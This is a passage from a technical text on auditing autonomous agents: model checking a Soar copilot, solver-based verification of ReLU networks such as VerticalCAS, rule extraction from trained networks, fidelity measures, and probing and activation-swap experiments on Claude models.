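The test applies only to models that always stop, which excludes a robot controller that runs until someone switches it off. The proof for the counting model also assumes that each request has one definite result, but in a full ACT-R model a request can fail because a chunk's activation is too low. The test is also too strict in one way, because it treats two runs that end with the same facts under different internal names as having different results. Gall and Frühwirth planned to relax this. Confluence doesn't show that the common result is right, so a robot that closes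 its gripper on air whichever rule fires first would still pass.

### A Soar copilot in a model checker

Engineers can test a requirement with a model checker. This program reads a description of the steps a system can take and a property the system should have, then searches for a run that violates the property. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample. If it establishes that no such run exists, it has proved that the system as described has the property.

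In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) applied the model checker nuXmv to a Soar agent. The agent was the copilot of a simulated aircraft for short flights within a city, and a human pilot had the final say in every decision. In one scenario, tall buildings make the GPS position unreliable. The agent detects that the GPS position differs from those given by a laser scanner (lidar) and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), and tells the pilot, who can agree or disagree. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot aborts the landing, and the agent suggests another site and a route to it.

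The researchers divided the proof into two parts. They first specified what they required of the agent and expected of the pilot, and proved that if both behaved accordingly, the team would have certain safety properties. For example, the team would keep using the current sensor if the pilot disagreed that it was unreliable. The researchers then had to show that the Soar agent met its requirements.

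For this, they wrote a program that translates Soar rules into nuXmv's language. It lists all the variables in the rules and replaces Soar's abbreviations with full names. The if-part of each rule becomes a condition, and the then-part becomes the value a variable takes next. For example, a Soar rule proposes the operator "takeoff" if the state is named "takeoff", the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9. The translation sets the next value of the variable for the operator's name to "takeoff" if these three conditions hold. The translated model alternates between selecting a rule and applying it, to imitate Soar's decision cycle.

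One of the properties they checked was

$$(\text{sensor to use} = \text{nil}) \ \mathbf{U} \ \big(\text{pilot agrees} \land (\text{GPS error} \lor \text{lidar error} \lor \text{IMU error})\big)$$

where $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". In words, the agent does not choose a new sensor until it has found an error in one of the three sensors and the pilot has agreed. nuXmv proved this for the translated agent.

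The property is weaker than the requirement behind it, which also permits a switch only if another reliable sensor is available. An agent could satisfy the property by waiting for the pilot's agreement and then switch to a broken sensor. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared their agent with the requirements, they found that it didn't check for another reliable sensor. They describe the property as capturing the requirement's intent but not matching it exactly.

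The verification used 24 queries for the sensor scenario and 26 for the aborted landing. Some checked whether the aircraft could reach a certain state, such as an altitude above 10,000. Others checked whether a limit always held, such as a throttle of at most 1.0, or whether one event always led to another. The longest run for a query had 67 steps in the sensor scenario and 140 in the landing.

The model checker also needed a description of the aircraft, which the researchers based on data from the flight simulator. Without it, nuXmv returned counterexamples that the description had excluded. In one, the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, which is unrealistic. In another, the sensors failed but recovered before the agent could diagnose the fault. This is more plausible, since a loose connection can cause an intermittent fault. The proof doesn't cover anything that the description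 of the environment rules out, so an auditor should read that description as carefully as the properties.

### What the copilot study found

Formal verification and simulation together led to nine findings.

| Source of the error | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent's design | The agent had no response to the pilot's agreement or disagreement, because other software was handling it |
| Agent's design | The rules covered a throttle below 0.9 and above 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, and the throttle went above its limit of 1.0 |
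| Agent's design | The agent missed the pilot's choice after an aborted landing |
| Agent's design | The agent did not reset the signal to abort a landing after dealing with it |
| Agent's design | The agent did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it |
| Translation | The translator included a Soar element that it should have left out |
| Translation | The translator declared some variables as whole numbers although the agent used them as decimals |
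| Agent's requirements | A misplaced parenthesis affected the choice of the recommended sensor |
| Pilot's expected behaviour | The pilot's choice of a landing option came one step too late |

Five of the nine were design errors in the agent. The throttle error is a missing case, so a simple check of the rules might have found it without a model checker. Two more were translation errors, so for a time nuXmv was checking a model that did not match the agent. The study does not report how many errors the method missed, and nobody planted known errors to measure this.

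Wrong variable types were the most dangerous error for anyone relying on the proofs. Soar doesn't require programmers to say whether a variable holds a whole number, a decimal or a word, so the translator has to infer this from the rules. When it assigned the wrong type to a variable, such as the one for the air brake, nuXmv "proved" every property that should have failed. The researchers became suspicious because the proofs succeeded immediately.

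The error probably left the model with no possible runs. If the air brake has to be a whole number but a rule sets it to 0.5, there is no valid next state. A property counts as proved if no run violates it, so a model without runs satisfies every property, including both "the throttle is always 0" and "the throttle is never 0". An auditor can guard against this by also checking a few properties known to be false. If the model checker proves one of them, the auditor can't trust any of its other proofs.

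The translator also simplified how Soar chooses between operators. It recognised only two levels, with priority and without. It listed the cases for operators with priority first, and nuXmv uses the first case that matches. The model therefore can't properly represent a Soar agent that ranks three operators in order, or one that adds up numeric preferences. If two operators without priority are both possible, the model always takes the one listed first, whereas Soar might choose at random or reach an impasse. The proof would then cover only some of what the agent could do.

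Bhattacharyya and colleagues left learning for later work. Their translator takes a fixed set of rules, but a learning agent can add rules after the proof is finished, including the over-general rules that Soar's learning sometimes produces. Even if the original rules stay the same, a new one can fire before them and lead to a state the model checker never examined. An engineer using this method would have to turn learning off before deploying the agent, or translate the rules again and repeat all 50 queries whenever the agent learns something.

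### Adding a neural network

The robot could also judge distances with a neural network and leave the choice of action to rules. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues define agents of this type in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*. A network turns the state of the environment into a percept, such as "block within reach". Ordinary control logic uses the percept and the agent's private state to determine which actions are allowed. After the agent acts, the environment changes and the network produces a new percept.

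A network's inputs are usually decimals, so even one input has too many possible values to try. But many networks use a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$y = \max(0, x)$$

This function consists of two straight pieces. The researchers could therefore describe a whole network with linear inequalities and a yes-or-no variable for each unit to indicate which piece applies. This is a mixed-integer linear program, a kind of problem for which good commercial solvers exist. If $x$ is known to lie between $l$ and $u$, the constraints for one unit are

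$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,\delta, \qquad y \le x - l\,(1 - \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is 0 or 1. If $\delta$ is 1, they force $y$ to equal $x$. If $\delta$ is 0, they force $y$ to be 0.

To check a requirement, the engineer adds constraints that describe a violation and has the solver search for numbers that satisfy all the constraints. Suppose a network with a single unit computes $y = \max(0, 9 - d)$ for a block at distance $d$, and a rule closes the gripper if $y$ is at least 1. The requirement is that the gripper never closes if the block is 8.5 inches away or more, so the engineer adds $d \ge 8.5$ and $y \ge 1$. If $\delta$ is 0, $y$ has to be 0, which contradicts $y \ge 1$. If $\delta$ is 1, $y$ equals $9 - d$, which is at most 0.5. Neither value of $\delta$ gives a solution, so the requirement holds at every distance.

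If the rule closed the gripper at 0.4 instead, the solver could return the counterexample $d = 8.5$ and $y = 0.5$. Nobody has to work out what the network encodes about distance to get this answer. Each additional unit in the network adds another yes-or-no variable, so a network with 100 such units has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations of settings. Solvers can rule out most of them without trying them one by one, but the check requires so much computation because there are so many combinations.

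### Looking several steps ahead

An engineer needs to check more than a single decision, because the robot's action changes what it sees next. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that no algorithm can decide, for every system whose agent chooses actions with neural networks alone, whether the system will eventually reach a given state. The result holds even if the environment is completely predictable.

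The proof shows that such a system can imitate any computer program. Its state can include numbers with unlimited digits, which can serve as memory. For example, the number 0.201 can store the digits 2, 0 and 1. Adding 1 and dividing by 10 gives 0.1201, which puts a new digit in front. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting 1 removes it. Functions made of straight pieces, which ReLU networks can compute, are enough to do this and to decide which digit to write next. A method that could always determine whether the system reaches a certain state could therefore determine whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

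The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a particular robot. It also doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because they store numbers with a limited number of digits, but they have far too many states for this to help in practice. The researchers therefore limited the number of steps. They could then write a copy of the constraints for each step and connect the copies, so that the output of one step became the input of the next.

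They tested this on VerticalCAS, a system of nine neural networks that tells a pilot every second whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The pilot can follow the advice more or less sharply, so they allowed three accelerations at each step. In their example, the other aircraft is about 130 feet below and the pilot is descending towards it. The requirement is that the two aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after a given number of seconds.

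If the pilot starts by descending at 19.5 feet per second, the requirement holds throughout the six seconds examined. The table shows how long the proof took with three versions of the method. Two versions divide the problem into a separate program for each sequence of accelerations, and the third puts everything into one program.

| Seconds ahead | Separate programs | Solved in parallel | Solved one after another | One large program |
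|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 | 9 | 2.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.4 s |
| 3 | 27 | 10.7 s | 26 s | 23 s |
| 4 | 81 | 40 s | 110 s | no result in 2 hours |
| 5 | 243 | 146 s | 434 s | no result in 2 hours |
| 6 | 729 | 797 s | 2,174 s | no result in 2 hours |

The aircraft would not pass each other for another 25 seconds. Examining all 25 seconds in the same way would require $3^{25}$ programs, about 850 billion.

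Finding a violation is often much quicker than proving that there is none. With an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the parallel version took 1.7 seconds to find that the aircraft could be less than 98 feet apart after three seconds. The system had advised the pilot to climb every time, but the descent did not slow quickly enough. With a descent of 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft were too close for four seconds and then moved apart. Checking only the sixth second would have missed this, so an auditor has to make sure that the property covers every step.

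In theory, the worst-case difficulty of verification depends on the type of property. For the simplest type, that the system stays safe for a fixed number of steps, the problem is coNP-complete. This means a violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method always finds one, or rules one out, without the time growing exponentially in the worst case. For more complex properties, the problem is at least as hard and probably harder (PSPACE-hard, with an upper bound of coNEXPTIME). The same bounds apply to the agents that combine neural perception with symbolic action, where an engineer can also ask whether one aircraft has a strategy that keeps it safe whatever the other does.

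Kouvaros's 2023 overview of this work, *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, names scale as the main obstacle. In four years, his group's software for checking neural networks on their own had gone from handling a few thousand units to handling millions, including networks that Boeing developed to assist with landing. But agents that act repeatedly in an environment are harder to check than a network that gives one answer.

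Camera images also make the requirement difficult to state. VerticalCAS takes heights, speeds and times as input, so "less than 100 feet apart" is a simple inequality. There is no such formula for "this picture shows a block 9 inches away". Engineers often check instead that tiny changes to a particular picture don't change the network's answer. A network can pass this test and still be wrong about the distance if it gives the same wrong answer for all the slightly altered pictures.

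### From the model to the agent

Each of these proofs is about a mathematical model, so to apply it to the agent, an engineer needs separate evidence that the model matches the agent in the respects that matter. Gall and Frühwirth proved that their translation preserves every step of ACT-R as they define it, but the proof doesn't cover the software that a laboratory runs. The Soar translator has no such proof, and the researchers found two errors that it made. VerticalCAS's pilot can choose any acceleration within a range, but the model allows only three values, so the proofs don't cover the ones in between. None of these proofs can show that a number labelled "distance" is the distance to the block.

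The Soar copilot also repeated commands to other software because they took a moment to take effect. The engineers fixed this by having the agent store a copy of each command until it took effect. This fault could not occur in a model where every command takes effect by the next step, so a valid proof in that model that the agent never repeats a command would not have held for the aircraft.

A counterexample is easier to check against the real agent than a proof, because the engineer can put the agent in the same situation and see what it does. If the agent behaves as predicted, the fault is real; otherwise, the model is wrong somewhere. A proof covers too many situations to confirm this way, but the engineer can run the model and the agent on the same inputs and compare their states after each step. The engineer can also put a known fault into the agent's rules, translate them again, and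 see whether the model checker finds the fault. The record of the proof should identify the exact rules, network weights, software versions and learning settings it covers, so that a later auditor can tell whether the agent has changed.

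## Extracting readable rules from a trained network

A solver can prove that a small network never breaks a given requirement, but an engineer first has to know which requirement to test. A readable description of what the network has learned would help the engineer choose, and researchers have tried to extract rules from trained networks since the late 1980s. CLARION extracts rules while the agent runs and then uses them to choose actions. Most other methods produce rules that describe a network without affecting it.

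### How CLARION turns a success into a rule

In CLARION, a network at the bottom level estimates the value of each action, and rules at the top level recommend actions. Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998), in *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, explain how the network's successes become rules. A step counts as a success if the error that trains the network is above a threshold, meaning that the step turned out sufficiently better than the network had estimated. The agent writes a rule after a successful step if no existing rule covers it. The new rule's condition lists every detail of the situation before the step, and its conclusion is the action the agent took.

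In the earlier example, the network valued rolling forward at 0.5 and the error was 0.31. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot would write a rule for rolling forward in exactly that situation. But if practice had already brought the network's estimate to the correct 0.81, the error would be 0 and the same step would produce no rule. If someone switches on rule extraction only after the network has mastered a skill, the agent could perform well without ever writing a rule for it. Wilson and colleagues describe a simpler test for tasks with immediate feedback, which avoids this problem because it compares only the reward with the threshold.

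### Widening, narrowing and deleting rules

A new rule is very narrow, because it applies only when every detail is the same. The agent then counts how often the rule's action succeeds and fails in matching situations, using nearly the same test of success. It keeps separate counts for every variation of the condition that adds or removes one value. To compare two conditions $A$ and $B$ for the same action, it calculates the information gain

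$$IG(A,B) = \log_2\frac{P_A + 1}{P_A + N_A + 2} - \log_2\frac{P_B + 1}{P_B + N_B + 2}$$

where $P$ is the number of successes and $N$ the number of failures. Each fraction is the adjusted success rate that CLARION also uses as a rule's benefit. Its constants, 1 and 2, keep small samples from looking perfect, since a condition with one success and no failures gets a rate of 2/3 instead of 1.

For example, the robot has a rule that closes the gripper on a block 6 inches away. The table compares this rule with two wider versions and with one that closes the gripper in any situation.

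| Condition | Successes | Failures | Adjusted rate | Gain over the 6-inch rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 6 or 7 inches | 14 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 6 or 8 inches | 9 | 6 | 0.59 | −0.35 |
| Any situation | 20 | 30 | 0.40 | −0.89 |

The agent widens a rule if it beats the "any situation" rule by more than a set threshold and at least one wider version has a positive gain over the current rule. Here the 6-inch rule beats "any situation" by 0.89. If that exceeds the threshold, the agent adds 7 inches, because the version with 7 inches has the largest gain.

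If a rule's advantage over "any situation" falls below a second threshold, the agent looks for a value whose removal would improve the rule. It deletes the rule if no situation can match what remains. When a widened rule covers narrower ones, the agent sets those aside and can bring them back if it later narrows or deletes the wider rule.

Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with the sequence 1 2 3 2 3 4. The first rule might predict a 4 after exactly 1 2 3 2 3. Widening can make the first position irrelevant, and later the third, so the rule then applies whenever there is a 2 in second place and 2 3 at the end.

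The measure has side effects that matter in an audit. If a wider condition has 16 successes and 4 failures, its success rate matches the original rule's 80%, but its gain is about 0.04 because there are more trials. The agent may therefore widen a rule without any sign that the action works better in the added cases. Each change also resets the rule's counts, and Wilson and colleagues multiply all counts by 0.9 at the end of every episode. A printout made just after the agent added 7 inches would show none of the 16 trials that justified the change. To explain the change later, an engineer needs a log of the old rule, its counts and the thresholds.

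The counts also don't measure whether the rule agrees with the network. A rule starts from one choice by the network, but the agent revises it according to how well the action works, so the rule may recommend an action in situations where the network would choose another. The test of success also depends on the network, because it uses the network's estimate of how good the next situation is. If that estimate is too high, the counts overstate the rule's success.

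### The minefield experiments

Sun and colleagues tested CLARION on a task from the US Naval Research Laboratory. Volunteers steered a simulated submarine through a minefield to a target, using gauges for fuel, direction and distance, and seven sonar readings that covered the area from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right. An attempt failed if they hit a mine or ran out of fuel. The mines were placed at random for each attempt. In the standard condition, there were 60 mines, and each volunteer made 100 attempts a day for five days.

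The other conditions were meant to make people rely more or less on explicit knowledge. Some volunteers watched replays of a few attempts and explained what they had been thinking. Others made only 25 attempts and had to do this for 15 of them. A third group steered while listening to a list of words and responding to those from a certain category. In another test, volunteers practised with 30 mines, with or without the listening task, and then moved to 60 mines without it.

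The researchers compared ten people with ten runs of the model in each experiment. To imitate people who explained their thinking, they lowered the model's thresholds for learning rules and had it replay past episodes. They lowered the thresholds further to imitate people who explained too much and raised them to imitate people given a second task.

Both the people and the model learned less well with a second task and better with some explaining. Volunteers who explained too much succeeded in only 10% of attempts, against 33% for those who explained a moderate amount. Without one person who reached 60%, the 10% figure falls to about 3%. Sun and colleagues report that the model reproduced this collapse. In three of the conditions, they also compared how performance changed with practice and found correlations of 0.82 to 0.91 between the people and the model.

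The correlations are weaker support than they seem, because the researchers chose the model's settings for each condition, as in the simulation of Curran and Keele's experiment. Two learners that improve with practice also tend to have similar curves, even if they learn in different ways. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't directly verify the contribution of each level. They published success rates but not the rules the model learned, so the experiments don't show how well the rules described the network. The collapse is still a useful warning to designers that lowering the thresholds to get more readable rules may make the agent worse.

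### Rules that steer and rules that describe

The rules CLARION extracts affect what the agent does. In the sugar factory simulation by Slusarz and Sun, the final value of an action was 0.2 times the rules' recommendation (1 or 0) plus 0.8 times the network's value. If the network's values are 0.5 for action A and 0.7 for action B, then without a rule the agent almost never chooses A at the simulation's noise level. If a rule recommends A, the totals become 0.60 for A and 0.56 for B, and the agent chooses A about 98% of the time. Giving the model the rule of thumb about choosing the halfway level raised its score from 2.3 to 4.1 on-target trials out of ten.

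Some readable rules in CLARION do not come from the network. In the factory simulation, the modellers supplied four families of formulas, and the agent tested candidates from one family after another. The third family included the formula that controlled the factory, apart from the noise. If the agent kept this formula, that would show the formula fitted the factory, but not that the network had discovered it.

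Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, define extraction more narrowly. The method must leave the network unchanged and produce something people can understand, such as rules or a tree, whose predictions approximate the network's on the intended kind of data. By this definition, the extracted rules only describe the network. A mistake in them can mislead an auditor, but it can't make the robot drop a block, and correcting the rules won't correct the robot. In CLARION, the rules are part of the agent, so a mistaken rule is a fault in the agent.

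### Reading rules from the weights

A network's weights are easier to read if the network started out as a set of rules. Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, used a program called KBANN to convert a specialist's rules into a network. Each term in the rules became a unit, and strong links represented the conditions. At first, the network gave exactly the same answers as the rules. KBANN also added weak links to other inputs, so that training could correct the rules where they were wrong or incomplete. After training, the researchers turned the network back into rules.

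The obvious way to extract rules is to search each unit's links for every combination that is enough to switch the unit on. A unit with 7 links has 128 combinations to check, but one with 50 has about $10^{15}$. Towell and Shavlik instead looked for rules of the form "if at least N of these M conditions hold".

In their example, unit Z switches on if the total from its active links is more than 10.9. Three links, from A, C and F, have weights near 6, and four others have weights near 1. The program groups links with similar weights and gives every link in a group the group's average, here 6.1 and 1.1. It then looks for groups that never affect whether Z switches on. The four weak links add up to 4.4, so with one strong link the total is 10.5, which is too low. Two strong links give 12.2, which is enough without the weak ones. The program can therefore drop the weak links and write "if 2 of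 A, C and F, then Z". Expressing this with ordinary rules would take three rules, and expressing a requirement for 5 of 10 conditions would take 252.

Real units are rarely this tidy. The program usually drops a group if no training example depends on it, although an unusual case outside the training set might. It also readjusts the units' thresholds after simplifying the weights, so the final rules describe an altered copy of the network.

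The method also assumes that each unit is almost always fully on or fully off, and that training hasn't changed what the units stand for. Towell and Shavlik found that this was true of their networks, but not of networks that start with random weights. Most neural networks start that way, so the method doesn't work on them.

They tested the method on two problems in molecular biology, recognising promoters, the places in DNA where a cell starts to copy a gene, and finding the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and those it cuts out. The specialists' original rules classified 50% and 61% of examples correctly. The extracted rules did much better, and on new examples they made no more errors than the networks. One original rule required the letters TATAAT at a certain place in the DNA, whereas the new rules accepted partial matches.

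The promoter network had 3,000 links, so a page of rules was a great simplification. However, some of the rules still contained weights and thresholds, and the researchers judged readability themselves. They also measured how often the rules and the network were right, but not how often the two gave the same answer. They suggest that the rules were sometimes more accurate than the network because simplification removed details the network had learned from its particular training examples. That would help a biologist, but an auditor needs to know about those details too.

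### Fitting rules to inputs and outputs

Other methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. An engineer feeds the network many inputs, records its answers, and trains a simpler model to reproduce them. The simpler model is often a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the input. Each path through the tree ends in an answer and can be read as a rule. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced in 1995, is an early example. The approach works for any kind of network, but the result depends on which inputs the engineer chose.

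*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) examines a method that combines the two approaches. The method also trains a decision tree, but the tree branches on the network's activations. The resulting rules refer to real parts of the network, but a condition on one unit means little to an auditor who doesn't know what the unit responds to.

Researchers disagree about whether rules extracted after training can ever match a network exactly. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that such rules will always differ from the network, and proposes networks that engineers can read directly as logical formulas if the units meet certain conditions. Exact translations exist for some other models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that turns a large collection of decision trees into one tree that gives the same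 answer for every input. However, checking whether a given tree matches the collection is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Exact rules can also exist for small networks, but an exact description of a large network may be too long for anyone to read.

### Fidelity, accuracy and readability

People can judge an extracted rule set by its fidelity, accuracy and readability. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules give the same answer as the network, and accuracy is the share in which they give the right answer. Readability is how easily the intended reader can understand and use the rules. Researchers often use the number of rules or conditions as a proxy for it.

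Fidelity and accuracy can differ even when both look high. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracts rules in a logic programming language. In one of its tests, the network was right 96.3% of the time and the rules were right 94% of the time. These two figures alone allow a fidelity anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7%. It is lowest if the rules and the network make mistakes on different cases, and highest if the rules repeat all the network's mistakes and add some of their own.

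A single fidelity score can also hide failures in rare cases. Suppose an engineer tests rules for the gripper robot on 950 ordinary cases and 50 emergencies, in which someone's hand is in the way. The network stops the robot in all of the emergencies and none of the ordinary cases. The rules agree with the network in all of the ordinary cases but only 10 of the emergencies. Their overall fidelity is 960/1,000, or 96%, but in emergencies it is 20%. Rules that never stopped the robot would still score 95% overall.

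One way to detect this is to correct for agreement that would occur by chance, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The network continues in 95% of cases and the rules in 99%, so chance alone would give 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.94. Kappa is then only about 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for simple rules that match networks trained on tables of data, requires a kappa of at least 0.8.

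It is still best to report fidelity separately for the cases that matter most. *ReasonX* (2026) reports fidelity for each leaf of a decision tree, so users can see which rules are unreliable. These scores wouldn't reveal the problem if the tree put emergencies and ordinary cases in the same leaf, so the engineer also has to choose the important groups in advance. If the test data contain no emergencies, no score based on them will reveal the problem.

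*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a formula can closely match a network's predictions and still predict real outcomes much less accurately than the network does. Eshbaugh trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. Measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match, the formula scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78, and the network scored 0.87. The small part of the network's behaviour that the first formula missed therefore mattered for predicting costs.

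In a second test, on California house prices, he trained the models without the areas in the lowest and highest tenths of income. Fidelity was about 0.65 for middle incomes and for the highest, but fell to 0.29 for the lowest. The network predicted prices better than the formula for middle incomes but worse for the highest, although fidelity was nearly the same. These are small networks and a very simple kind of description, but the distinction between fidelity and accuracy applies to rules as well. An auditor who wants to know whether the robot acts correctly has to compare its actions with the right ones, because rules that copy a faulty network perfectly have a fidelity of 100%.

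Readable rules are harder to extract from more complex networks. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested simple models that explain one decision at a time by imitating the network on similar inputs. As the researchers added layers to the network, the fidelity of linear formulas fell most steeply, while the fidelity of ordinary decision trees levelled off or dropped after two or three layers. The study's own method stayed more faithful to the network, but it uses trees with gradual thresholds, which are harder to read as plain rules.

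### What the survey of the field found

Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that combined deep neural networks with rules, logic or other symbols. Of these, 79 extracted symbolic knowledge after training, 71 injected it during training, and 123 built symbolic reasoning into the system. They see a move away from explaining trained networks. These shares are a rough guide to the field, because they used a program for part of the selection and took papers from a limited set of journals and conferences.

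They found that short rule lists and small trees often match a network closely on tabular data. For images, the extracted rules tend to become too long to read or to cover only a few cases. They warn that a description of the whole network can hide what it does in minority cases, and they recommend measuring fidelity for each group and extracting the rules again as the data change.

Injecting a rule doesn't ensure that the network obeys it. In a common method, training minimises

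$$L + \lambda L_{\text{sym}}$$

where $L$ is the ordinary error, $L_{\text{sym}}$ is a penalty for breaking the rule, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A robot trained in this way might still close its gripper near a hand if doing so reduced its ordinary error by more than the penalty. Stan and colleagues point out that only a strictly enforced constraint, for example one built into the network's structure, can guarantee that violations never happen.

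They also found that studies evaluate their methods in very different ways, which makes results hard to compare, and that few test their explanations on people. In one experiment they cite, with 3,800 participants, people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. A short rule list may therefore seem readable to its designers without helping an auditor find errors. Giving auditors a system with known faults would show whether they catch more of them with the rules than without.

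### What faithful rules show about the network

Even perfect fidelity doesn't show how a network reaches its answers. The network from the verification example computes $y = \max(0, 9 - d)$ for a block at distance $d$, and the robot closes its gripper if $y$ is at least 1. The rule "close the gripper if the block is 8 inches away or less" gives the same answer at every distance, but the number 8 isn't stored anywhere in the system. To adapt the robot to a 6-inch arm, an engineer would need to change the 9 to a 7 or the 1 to a 3, and the rule contains neither the 9 nor the 1.

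Extracted rules may match the network on every test case and still be wrong about what it responds to. If the red blocks in the tests are also the only brightly lit ones, rules that pick out blocks by colour will agree with a network that responds only to brightness. The engineer can separate the two explanations by testing a red block in shadow and a bright blue one. If the network selects the blue block and ignores the red one, the rules were wrong about colour. Extracted rules are useful for suggesting such tests, since each condition in them is a guess about what the network responds to.

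Testing new inputs can correct a false account of what the network responds to, but many internal processes could still produce the same answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* therefore adds a test that changes the network itself. The rule has to name the network components it relies on, and the researchers then disrupt the others, for example by making attention uniform outside one layer. If the rule no longer matches the network's answers, the earlier match depended on parts of the network that the rule left out. Rules that mention only inputs and outputs name no components, so an auditor can't test them this way without first finding out what the network's activations represent.

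## Finding what a neural component knows from its activations

Information can be present in a network without affecting what the robot does, like an unused mark in working memory. If the gripper robot uses a network to judge its reach from a camera image, the network's activations may differ between red and blue blocks even if colour has no effect on the answer. To learn whether the robot acts on colour, an engineer has to change those activations and see whether the gripper behaves differently.

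### Probes and the random-label control

A probe is a small model trained to read one property from a network's neural activations. The engineer runs the network on many inputs whose properties are already known, saves the neural activations of one layer, and trains the probe to predict the property from them. A linear probe computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of neural activations, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. Training sets $w$ and $b$ and leaves the network alone. If a layer has two units with neural activations 2 and −1, and the probe has weights 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82.

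Engineers prefer a simple probe, such as a linear one, because a powerful probe could compute the property even if the activations don't represent it explicitly, just as a person can work out 5 from "the fifth root of 3125". But even a linear probe can memorise labels. Suppose the pictures show 200 scenes, each photographed many times, and the probe has to predict whether the block is within reach. As a control, the engineer uses a coin toss to choose one label for all the pictures of each scene, then trains the same kind of probe again. The coin tosses are unrelated to reach, so the new probe can score well only by recognising the scenes and memorising their labels.

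If the probe gets 92% of new pictures right with the real labels and 85% with the random ones, the 92% is weak evidence that the network represents reach, because the probe could get most of that score by memorising scenes. If the score on random labels were 52%, close to guessing, the 92% would be much stronger evidence. The engineer can also test the probe on scenes it was not trained on.

A probe that passes both tests still shows only a correlation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a probe may recover information that a model encodes but doesn't use. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be in another layer or in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum. For example, the component might encode that a block is within reach by activating exactly one of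 two units.

### What a change to the neural activations can show

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, had Claude complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude answered 8, although the word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then changed the neural activations to test whether the model had identified the animal as a step toward its answer.

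They had already found a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary, meaning a list of numbers as long as the list of neural activations in a layer. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the neural activations contained and exchanged the two amounts:

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and $c_s$ and $c_t$ are the amounts of each in $h$. If the amounts were 5 and 1, the swap makes them 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. After the swap, Claude answered 6.

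When swapping activations changes a network's answer to the one researchers predicted, the result shows that later layers used something the swap changed. The correct prediction makes the result persuasive, because almost any large change can make a network give a wrong answer. For the same reason, an intervention that only makes performance worse needs a comparison with random changes of the same size.

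The direction for "France" might also partly overlap with the one for "Paris", in which case swapping France for China would put some of the answer "Beijing" directly into the network. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers themselves. This worked only in later layers than swapping the unspoken country did, which suggests that the model first identified the country and then used it.

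A negative result shows only that this change, in this place, didn't affect the behaviour. The network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere or store it in a form that the direction doesn't capture. Across 50 two-step questions like the one about the spider, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures don't show that the models skipped the intermediate step.

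### Two routes through a language model

The directions for words come from a method that Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$ it computes

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of neural activations at position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list in the last layer at the same or a later position. The fraction is a table of slopes that shows how much each number in the last layer changes when a number in layer $\ell$ changes slightly. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many positions in 1,000 texts. The model's own last step turns the final neural activations into a score for every word, so the researchers can apply the table and then that step to any middle layer. The result is a ranked list of words that the layer makes the model more likely to produce,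 now or later.

In a text about legs, the pattern for a spider might raise the score of "eight". Averaging over many texts tends to cancel out the effects of particular questions.

At any point in a text, about 25 of these word directions are clearly active. Together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the neural activations. The J-space is the part of the activations that a few word directions can describe.

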